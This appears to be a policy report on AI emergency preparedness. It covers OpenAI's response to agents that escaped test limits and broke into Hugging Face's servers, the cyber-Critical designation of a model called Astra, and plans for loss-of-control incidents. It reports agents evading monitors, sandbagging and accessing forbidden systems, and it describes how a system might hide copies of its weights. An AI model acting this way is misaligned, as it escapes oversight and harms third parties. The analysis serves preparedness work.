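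OpenAI could have noticed the problem much earlier. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and an internal team saw both the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the people handling it did not know what that team had seen. They fixed what they took to be an ordinary security problem and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board, and on 11 July they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion the next day and went public on 21 July.

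OpenAI had anticipated this danger at the High level of its framework. Under that framework, a model able to get past sandboxes (sealed environments for running untrusted code) or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but had not run them on these tests. The 2025 version of the framework had also given safety drills a lower priority, in favour of continuous attacks on the company's own safeguards. A drill might have shown that a warning noticed by one team would not reach the people in charge of an emergency.

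OpenAI (2026) listed its first responses in the July disclosure and later updates. It deactivated and encrypted the research model, tightened its controls, which slowed research, and briefed the board's safety committee regularly. It also stopped all research cluster runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared them to resume one by one. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

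### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, the OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton said that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The slowdown followed the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part, and began before the evaluators reached their conclusion about Astra.

OpenAI reached that conclusion on the evening of 6 August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, states that because of expert assessments and tests over the previous few days, the company "cannot rule out" Critical ability. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. It promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI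 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House, and suggested that no leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking fears before.

On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause. It said the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence about the models' behaviour, and a significant number of Astra jobs also remained paused. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, the first of the company's models at that level, and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

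News reports tended to conflate the two causes. OpenAI encouraged this on 18 August when it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The later posts make it possible to tell the causes apart.

| What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | The incident |
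| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, including some of Astra's training | The incident |
| Required monitoring of all training and tests with tools for models as capable as Sol or more so | The incident |
| Paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security requirements | The threshold |
| Required monitoring of every use of Astra with tools | The threshold |
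| Held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August | Both, by OpenAI's account |
| Delayed Astra's release to strengthen protections against misuse | The threshold |

The two-week pause, the longest interruption to training for which OpenAI gave a duration, followed an accident. If the July tests had gone smoothly, the threshold might have led to a shorter delay, and OpenAI would have had fewer new safeguards ready when it needed them for Astra.

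### The 30-minute rule

The August posts include an emergency protocol with deadlines. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something of concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

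The rule is a good one because it makes staff justify carrying on rather than stopping. In July, agents kept working for eight days after breaking into Hugging Face before an alert at OpenAI led anyone to them. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it knew what to look for. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the model runs it covers, though the figure varies a lot between jobs.

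The published wording leaves some leeway, since OpenAI "aims" to send alerts on time and "expects" teams to pause. Its post about the incident describes strengthening an existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan with clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who may stop or restart a run. The post does not name the people with those powers. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

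OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, gives a more serious reason for doubt. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI stresses that the model did these things mostly under instruction, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Even so, OpenAI reported that its main warning system had become less reliable with the first model it was meant to protect against. Astra's high scores cannot have come from holding back, but a later model's low score on a threshold test would now be weaker evidence that it is safe.

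### What OpenAI showed and who checked it

OpenAI gave no test scores on 7 August, when it first announced that Astra might be Critical. On 1 September it published several kinds of evidence:

- Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training.
- It therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control far more often than Sol and with far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
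- In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer beneath it. On a hardened operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI withheld the details of the two unreported flaws while it informed the software's maintainers. It also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. A programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to come next.

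The evidence that the safeguards worked came from OpenAI's own tests too. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also built a trap from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol, without its usual protections, tried to do so in 56 percent of trials, and Astra in none. Six days after release, OpenAI added a clarification to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that explained how the trap related to Astra's training and warned that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

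Some information came out too late for outsiders to influence the decisions. On 18 August, Forlini said it was difficult to tell whether the new protocols were adequate without a full account of the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had told her magazine, *Fortune*, that close attention to agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, along with a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. The security firm CrowdStrike had helped to check the facts. The large training run resumed on 28 August, which left outside experts almost no time to object, and OpenAI released its evidence about Astra's abilities on 1 September.

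Other organisations did test Astra's hacking ability. The security company Irregular, whose FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware, reports its results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
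| CyScenarioBench, complete attacks | 27% | 59% |

In these figures, success rates at least doubled wherever either model succeeded at all, but Astra still failed most of the Hard challenges and all of the Elite ones. This doesn't contradict the Critical designation, which does not require a model to defeat every system. However, the standard of "many" hardened systems is vague, and the decision depended on OpenAI's judgment.

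### The British test in December

Stronger support came three months after the release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, a small and weakly defended network. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In the hardest, Zero Energy, the designers strengthened the security controls and left no deliberate way in.

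*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security company SpecterOps. Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had designated in September, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

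The result is the clearest measurement of a capability jump between two of OpenAI's models, but the change from no successes to success on every attempt makes the jump look larger than it probably was. A range like this is a long chain of steps, and a model gets credit only if it completes all of them, so a moderate improvement at every step can turn constant failure into constant success. Irregular's graded results, in which success rates rose by a factor of about two to four and a half, are probably a better measure of the improvement.

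AISI, a government tester, ran its tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The results therefore do not show what the public could do with Astra. AISI did conclude that they support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. OpenAI had made the first designation alone and under commercial pressure.

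### How well the commitment held

The case for the plan rests mainly on what OpenAI did on 6 and 7 August. It had defined the trigger long before, applied it while still unsure whether Astra had crossed the line, and told the public within a day. The public therefore learned about Astra's hacking ability four weeks before the model's release, without the delay of several months that Kokotajlo had thought typical. OpenAI's framework allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but OpenAI did not cite that clause in its August posts. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for future cases.

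Kokotajlo's warning fits the July incident better. The research model behind that incident was more capable than Sol, OpenAI did not intend to release it, and the public learned of it because it had attacked another company.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its commitment to halt development. Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to pause development once a model reached the threshold. OpenAI paused some work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. One defence is that OpenAI has to halt only once a model has reached Critical. OpenAI made that finding on 1 September, and by then it had set out the safeguards such a model needed. But the framework also requires extra safeguards during the development of models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical, and OpenAI trained Astra further in August while still working out what those safeguards should be.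 It specified them in blog posts and in the course of the work, although it had expected to update the framework first. OpenAI probably kept to the letter of the commitment, because the commitment leaves so much to the company's judgment.

OpenAI also decided on its own to end the pause. It reported on 1 September that the large run had resumed after it put new safety and security requirements in place, but did not say in that post what test result would have kept the run on hold. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and would otherwise have lost more researchers. He told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on "how hard it is to verify alignment internally". OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and neither had stopped developing models.

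In its post of 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework. OpenAI says the revision will bring the new safeguards together across training and release, and that it intends to involve outside organisations. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a companion document that explained how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union but kept the Preparedness Framework as their foundation.

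The rewrite of the framework has to settle what happens after Critical. OpenAI released its first model rated High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and its first rated Critical in September, and in November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch. Critical is the highest level in the 2025 framework, so a model that hacked far better than either version of Astra would get the same rating and wouldn't trigger any further promise by OpenAI to stop.

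## Published plans for losing control of an AI system

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got no further because the company noticed them and shut them out. OpenAI has since tightened the rules for its own staff, but no company's rules would be enough for a system that had copied itself onto computers in several countries. Governments would have to decide what to switch off, and somebody would need the authority to give the order. Researchers call it loss of control when an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that control is hard to regain.

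Researchers have published emergency plans for losing control of an AI system since at least 2024. No government appears to have published one, though a Chinese standards committee has issued a more general protocol for companies that offer generative AI. Other governments rely on risk registers and broad strategies. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to warn each other of AI incidents.

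### RAND on detection, escalation and containment

In July 2025, RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, published one of the early plans, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). It covers an incident from the first warning until someone stops it.

RAND's researchers think detection of a loss of control is weak because experts disagree about which abilities could lead to it and which warning signs matter most. Researchers have found signs of deception, self-preservation and self-copying in advanced models, but nobody has turned these into a shared list. Detection also depends on the developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards with little independent checking. A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, and if its weights are public, anyone can modify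 it and run it where nobody is watching. RAND's researchers want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and they want governments to track large computing resources.

Escalation is the decision that a problem has become an emergency. Somani and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks handled it inconsistently, with no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols, and that governments protect employees who raise the alarm and consider requiring developers to report incidents. OpenAI published a protocol of this kind, with 30-minute deadlines, about a year later and after an accident.

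The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale that could fill the gap. At level 2, warning signs appear as isolated incidents in released products, or several research findings point to the same problem. At level 3, the incidents form a consistent pattern. The signs of level 4 are widespread incidents, several indicators in one case, evidence that a system is strategically hiding what it does, and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The scale relies heavily on incidents "in production", meaning in products already in use, while the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test. The attack reached level 4 if measurable harm alone is enough, but not if all four signs are necessary.

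Containment is the least developed step. Somani and colleagues write that firewalls, malware detection and similar tools are essential but may not be enough, and may fail altogether if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures, that everyone fund research into better ones, and that governments help protect model weights and the algorithms behind them from theft.

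The main recommendations assign these tasks to broad groups, such as developers, governments and AI safety institutes. RAND's researchers were writing for governments in general and could hardly name an office in each. Still, the Hugging Face incident shows why naming a specific office matters. OpenAI mostly failed at escalation, as RAND's diagnosis would suggest, because early warnings did not reach the people in charge. But the first people to recognise an attack worked for the company under attack. A plan that relies on developers to report also needs a way for victims to report, even if they do not know whose model is responsible.

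### Accidents and adversaries

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University covers what to do after a loss of control is detected. He limits his framework to catastrophic cases, in which regaining control would be either extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, an emergency plan is useless and only earlier preparation can help. If it is extremely costly, the response depends on whether anything is resisting the effort to regain control.

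Gruetzemacher calls a loss of control accidental when no AI system is resisting human control. For example, several systems might interact faster than people can follow and drain an electricity grid or a financial market. Breaking the link between the systems ends the problem, so he recommends installing circuit-breakers in advance. These are automatic cut-offs that operators can quickly reset. Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices plunge, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when readings leave the safe range. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system works against the people trying to contain it. For this case, Gruetzemacher borrows the escalation ladder from nuclear strategy. Officials at progressively higher levels authorise harsher measures, and each measure stays in place until they have verified that it worked.

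Both kinds of response target the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power that an AI system needs to keep running. The table lists his three classes.

| Class | Against an adversarial system | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre affected | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, steps that a person must approve |
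| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying computing power, coordinated international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, emergency controls on computing |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Turning off power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting cross-border links |

Gruetzemacher argues that governments and companies could install circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty. A stock exchange can trigger its circuit-breaker when prices fall by a measured amount, but RAND's researchers found no agreed warning signs for AI, so someone would first have to decide what measurement should trigger an AI circuit-breaker.

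The rule for moving up a class is even harder to apply. Gruetzemacher considers a measure justified once the damage from the incident is of the same order as the damage the measure would do. If only damage already done counts, an adversarial system could grow much stronger while officials wait. If expected damage counts, officials must forecast the behaviour of an unfamiliar system within hours. Shutting down power, a Class 2 measure, could deprive billions of people of medical care, food and water, so Gruetzemacher requires extremely high confidence and approval at the highest political level. He admits that leaders may not be able to reach that confidence quickly.

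Containment would not end the threat. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits up its weights and hides them on many people's household devices, along with a small program that follows the news. When reports suggest that the authorities are relaxing their measures, the program reassembles the system, which has now learned from a failed attempt. He therefore adds a step called threat neutralisation, which officials must complete before they lift any containment measures. One option is an AI that hunts down the remaining copies, though it might need to be as unconstrained as its target. Replacing the affected networks and computers would be more reliable, but he doubts that any government would pay for it unless the damage were already near-existential.

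His proposals for resilience are more practical. Some would move scenarios from "impossible" to "extremely costly". Robots could require regular authorisation from equipment that people control, enforced in hardware so that software could not override it. Power plants could keep a physical shutdown switch that no cyberattack can disable. Reserves of food and medicine, along with spare power capacity, would make the response itself less harmful. Leaders who know that a shutdown is survivable are more likely to order one in time. Gruetzemacher adds that visible preparations might deter an AI system from trying to take control. That is a reason to publish at least some of them, since they can only deter a system that has information about them.

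Resilience of this kind would cost less than halting AI development, but Gruetzemacher concedes that it would still take significant resources and that it is unclear which organisation could manage the work. The framework omits detection and verification, so it does not explain how officials would tell during an incident whether an accident or an adversary had caused it, although their choice of response depends on the answer. Because a widely distributed system would cross borders, no country could deal with a major incident alone without violating other countries' sovereignty.

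In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research set out a plan for policymakers who want to prepare now. Gruetzemacher considers it more specific than RAND's. Like the other plans, it has no official standing.

### Planning without likelihoods

An escalation ladder is useful only to a government that can carry out its steps. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask what a government would need to be able to do. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those with the greatest expected harm. This can fail even for familiar dangers. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. For AI, experts' forecasts differ by orders of magnitude, so a ranking by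 likelihood would depend mostly on whose forecast the government chose.

In capability-based planning, which defence and disaster agencies have used for years, planners collect a wide variety of scenarios without asking how likely each is, and look for abilities that many of the scenarios require. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. An official can suppose this happened today and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and which law would let it force the cloud company to act.

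The researchers chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Within each class they varied three yes-or-no features. For loss of control, these were whether few or many actors had the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had been improving itself. This gives up to eight combinations per class, and the resulting library holds 28 scenarios. The aim is to spread the scenarios out rather than concentrate them on one favoured threat. Of the 15 planning scenarios that the US government once used, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities that planners drew from them.

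In the second step, the researchers rated government capabilities against each scenario. A capability is an action paired with a target, such as containing a deployed model. They asked whether the capability applied (A), whether a competent government could improvise it in time (D) and whether the response would fail without it (N). They then scored its effectiveness (E) and side effects (X) from 1 to 3. Each scenario also has a severity (S), from 1 for a national crisis to 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

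Finally, a government picks a rule that matches its priorities and counts the share of scenarios in which each capability passes.

| Rule | Condition | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | A holds, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2 | Whatever helps without backfiring |
| Decisive only | E = 3 and X ≤ 2 | Whatever changes the course of the crisis |
| Do no harm | E ≥ 2 and X = 1 | Whatever helps and costs only money and effort |
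| Load-bearing | N holds and E ≥ 2 | Whatever helps and has no substitute |
| Worst case | N holds, E ≥ 2 and S = 3 | The same, in existential scenarios only |

The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that holds up, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept. But coordination, though useful in almost all scenarios, is rarely decisive. Under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions passed in one of 28 scenarios (4 percent), while containing deployed models passed in nine (32 percent).

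Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. Some required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, so the response would fail if even one were missing. If a government had a 90 percent chance of having each of the 12 ready, and the chances were independent, it would have all of them ready only about 28 percent of the time. The raters also judged that governments could not improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities during a crisis. For biological and cyber scenarios, by contrast, existing institutions could supply several.

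These figures illustrate a method and are weak evidence about the world. The small research team did the rating itself and scored each capability at most twice. The full grid has 65 × 28 = 1,820 combinations, each needing several judgments from several experts. For capabilities that no government has used, the ratings are informed guesses. The method also does not account for how well prepared any real government is. It can help a minister decide which capabilities to acquire, but it does not specify triggers for using them.

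Its account of the UK is better supported. The British government bases its public National Risk Register on a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the assessment needs a likelihood for every risk. It excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any that assessors consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. It also treats AI as a chronic pressure that makes other dangers worse, so a sudden AI emergency does not fit its format. Some forecasts now put catastrophic AI risks well above the likelihood floor, and a capability jump could start and finish inside two years, but the assessment cannot include such a risk until assessors accept a likelihood estimate. The UK's AISI can show that a model takes over a hardened network in every completed run, but that result does not measure how often this will happen in the outside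 world, which the assessment requires.

The UK has a second process, the National Capabilities Assessment, which tests what the government could do in a crisis. The 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the UK's response capabilities, and outside challengers probed its findings for the first time. Mengesha and colleagues consider the process the only existing way for the UK to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. But it has no set of AI scenarios, and the government hasn't named anyone to work out what such a crisis would require. The official document *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five possible worlds but doesn't derive any actions from them.

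### What China and the United States have adopted

China has written AI into its general emergency system. The country's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for mass monitoring and prevention. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

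The most detailed Chinese document is a set of emergency guidelines for generative AI services, which the national standards committee TC260 issued in September 2025 after publishing a draft the previous December. The guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what providers should do in each of four phases. They recommend that providers automatically monitor a model's inputs and outputs, and assess their own response after an incident. Outsiders can read the severity levels, but the guidelines are addressed to companies, and the incidents they cover include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. Zhang and colleagues judge that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, and do less about catastrophes. A separate, non-binding TC260 framework added the principle "prevent loss of control" in its 2025 update.

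Zhang and colleagues propose linking this system to the capability thresholds that developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI use. In the prevention phase, a Chinese developer would publish its thresholds and safeguards. In the monitoring phase, it would test its models at set intervals so that officials could keep track of the danger. They want regulators to make this compulsory. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI already released a voluntary framework in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" call for extra protection and oversight, and its "red lines" can lead to limits on development or release.

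The proposal fits the Chinese system well because it needs no new institution. But Zhang and colleagues compare their aim to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and a threshold would not help an official once a system was already out of control. The tests might also stay secret. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication without publishing the results.

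American policy covers emergencies in less detail. The White House released an AI Action Plan in July 2025, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) considered a good foundation but still "a high-level blueprint" that left unclear who had the authority to do what. The cybersecurity agency CISA has a playbook, developed through tabletop exercises, for sharing information about AI security incidents. New laws in California, New York and the European Union require or will require developers to report serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues point out that each of these laws rests on the assumption that an agency can trace the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage.

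### The US-China incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical. Each government commits to setting up "a bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for all AI. The governments also created a regular dialogue on AI, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

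A near miss may have hurried the American and Chinese governments along. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) (roughly, "What exactly did China and the US discuss about AI?") retells a CNN report of 18 September that an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the spring, during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Two days after CNN's story, American and Chinese negotiators met in New York for eight hours. The Chinese commentator infers the link between the near miss and the channel from the dates. Neither government has made that link, and the Pentagon declined to comment on CNN's report.

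If the commentator is right, the channel will most likely be used for a different problem from the one the researchers' plans address. A mistaken report about a ship is an error by people who trusted an AI system they still controlled. A telephone call could clear that up, but it would help less if a model were copying itself across data centres in both countries, because the two sides would need to have agreed beforehand on who would shut down what.

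The public knows little else about how the channel would work. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that it would let the two countries alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Huxiu had reported in September that China had not named anyone to run its end. The two sides had not settled who would decide whether a threat was serious enough to report, and China did not want the United States alone to define such a threat. After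 the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported agreement on "minimum guardrails". Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it.

The channel's existence is therefore the only layer of a plan that is public. No trigger for using it has been published because the governments had apparently not agreed on one, which is a more serious gap than keeping an agreed trigger secret. Without one, each government can stay silent about an embarrassing accident and still claim to have kept its word. Each has another reason to stay silent, because an alert would reveal to a rival what its models can do. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, stress regular contact, which would at least give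 each side practice in judging the other's messages before it has to act on one.

Plans need not depend only on the United States and China. Chatham House, the British foreign affairs institute, suggests that international organisations could write protocols in advance and use them without waiting for states to agree on a treaty. Other proposals are for the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to extend its existing crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI, and for a UN technology office to write procedures for cross-border incidents.

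### What the missing details cost

None of the researchers' plans could contain a government's contact list. Readers lose almost nothing, because phone numbers go out of date quickly and only the people in the plan need them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which those people lack a contact. A company's AI speeds up its research two or three times, and the next model speeds it up tenfold. Some employees fear what their leaders will do with the new model but do not know whom in government to tell. By METR's measure, Anthropic is now roughly at the start of that scenario. The paper recommends a dedicated response unit, regular drills and a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency.

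A government can keep its officials' private phone numbers confidential and still publish a hotline and the name of the office in charge. Mengesha and colleagues advise governments to choose a lead institution for each type of crisis now, and to check which companies and allied regulators would take part in a response. They cite Chatham House's finding that in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic, governments built these response networks only after the crisis had started.

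The lack of legal triggers is a much more serious gap. Researchers can recommend cutting off a cloud company's customers, but only a legislature can give an official the power to order it. Until one does, an official who knows exactly when to act can only ask the company to do it. There is little reason to keep such powers secret, because cloud companies have to know which orders they must obey, and the public has an interest in knowing who could turn off its networks. Legal triggers are therefore the most useful thing a government could add to the published plans, even though they are the part researchers can help with least.

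Technical measures are missing for a different reason, which is that most of the ones that matter don't exist yet. Somani and colleagues say that containment depends on advances in AI safety research, and Gruetzemacher calls for much more technical work on his own examples, such as robots that stop unless people renew their authorisation. So the worry that a published plan informs those it is meant to stop has not yet arisen for these plans. Mengesha and colleagues did consider this worry for their list of weaknesses in government, and concluded that an adversary could work out the same weaknesses anyway.

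Some governments may hold better plans in private. Gruetzemacher notes that the Department of Homeland Security is responsible for American society's resilience, but that the public cannot tell whether its plans would still work after a nationwide loss of critical infrastructure. The department could say whether it has planned for that, and which official is responsible, without releasing the plan.

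## Tabletop exercises held by governments, researchers and companies

Wasil and colleagues recommended regular drills for AI emergencies. The cheapest kind is the tabletop exercise, which armies and disaster agencies have used for decades. Since 2024, officials, think tanks and AI companies have held tabletop exercises about AI, and they differ widely in how much they tell the public afterwards.

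### How an exercise runs

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND runs its exercises on AI. Between 10 and 16 people meet for two hours, without preparation. Each plays a member of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but need not imitate the person who holds it.

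The players work through the story in two stages, which RAND calls turns. In the first turn, an expert briefs them on intelligence reports and public information about an unfolding crisis. They can ask questions, but some of the answers do not exist yet. They discuss their goals, weigh options drawn up by their imaginary staff, and recommend one to the president. The second turn is set later, when the situation has usually got worse, so the players may discover that their first recommendation rested on a wrong guess.

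In the debrief that follows, the facilitator asks the players to reassess their earlier choices and, in some sessions, to "backcast", or work backwards from the crisis to find what could have prevented or softened it. A notetaker records the whole discussion. To produce an after-action report, RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several sessions and look for the questions on which decisions depended, the abilities players wished the government had, and the procedures they wished somebody had written.

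Tabletop exercises are good at exposing gaps in authority and communication. A written plan can go unchallenged when it says only that the government will isolate affected data centres. In an exercise, players have to say which department would give the order, under what law, and whom it would call. If every player thinks the power belongs to someone else, they have found a gap that exists whether or not the scenario ever happens.

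An exercise cannot show how likely its scenario is, because the designers chose it. Rich Girven of RAND writes that the goal "is not prediction but preparedness". RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, in which AI agents attack infrastructure around the world, is set in late 2025 or early 2026. No such attack happened in that period, but this does not discredit the exercise, because RAND had not forecast one.

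Exercises become a problem when other people treat a vivid scenario as evidence. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) argues that American debates about cybersecurity have done this for 30 years. In 1996, RAND published a study based on an exercise in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson notes that in the actual war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of the country's responses. One war is a small sample, and attackers in 1996 did not have AI agents, but the example is a reason not to read an after-action report as a forecast.

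### CISA's exercises of 2024

In June 2024, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. They came from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. The participants practised sharing information and responding together to a simulated cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system.

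Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that the four-hour exercise had helped CISA work out whom to contact in the companies after an AI incident, and the companies work out whom to contact in government. This result is modest but useful, because not knowing whom to contact can delay an emergency response by hours.

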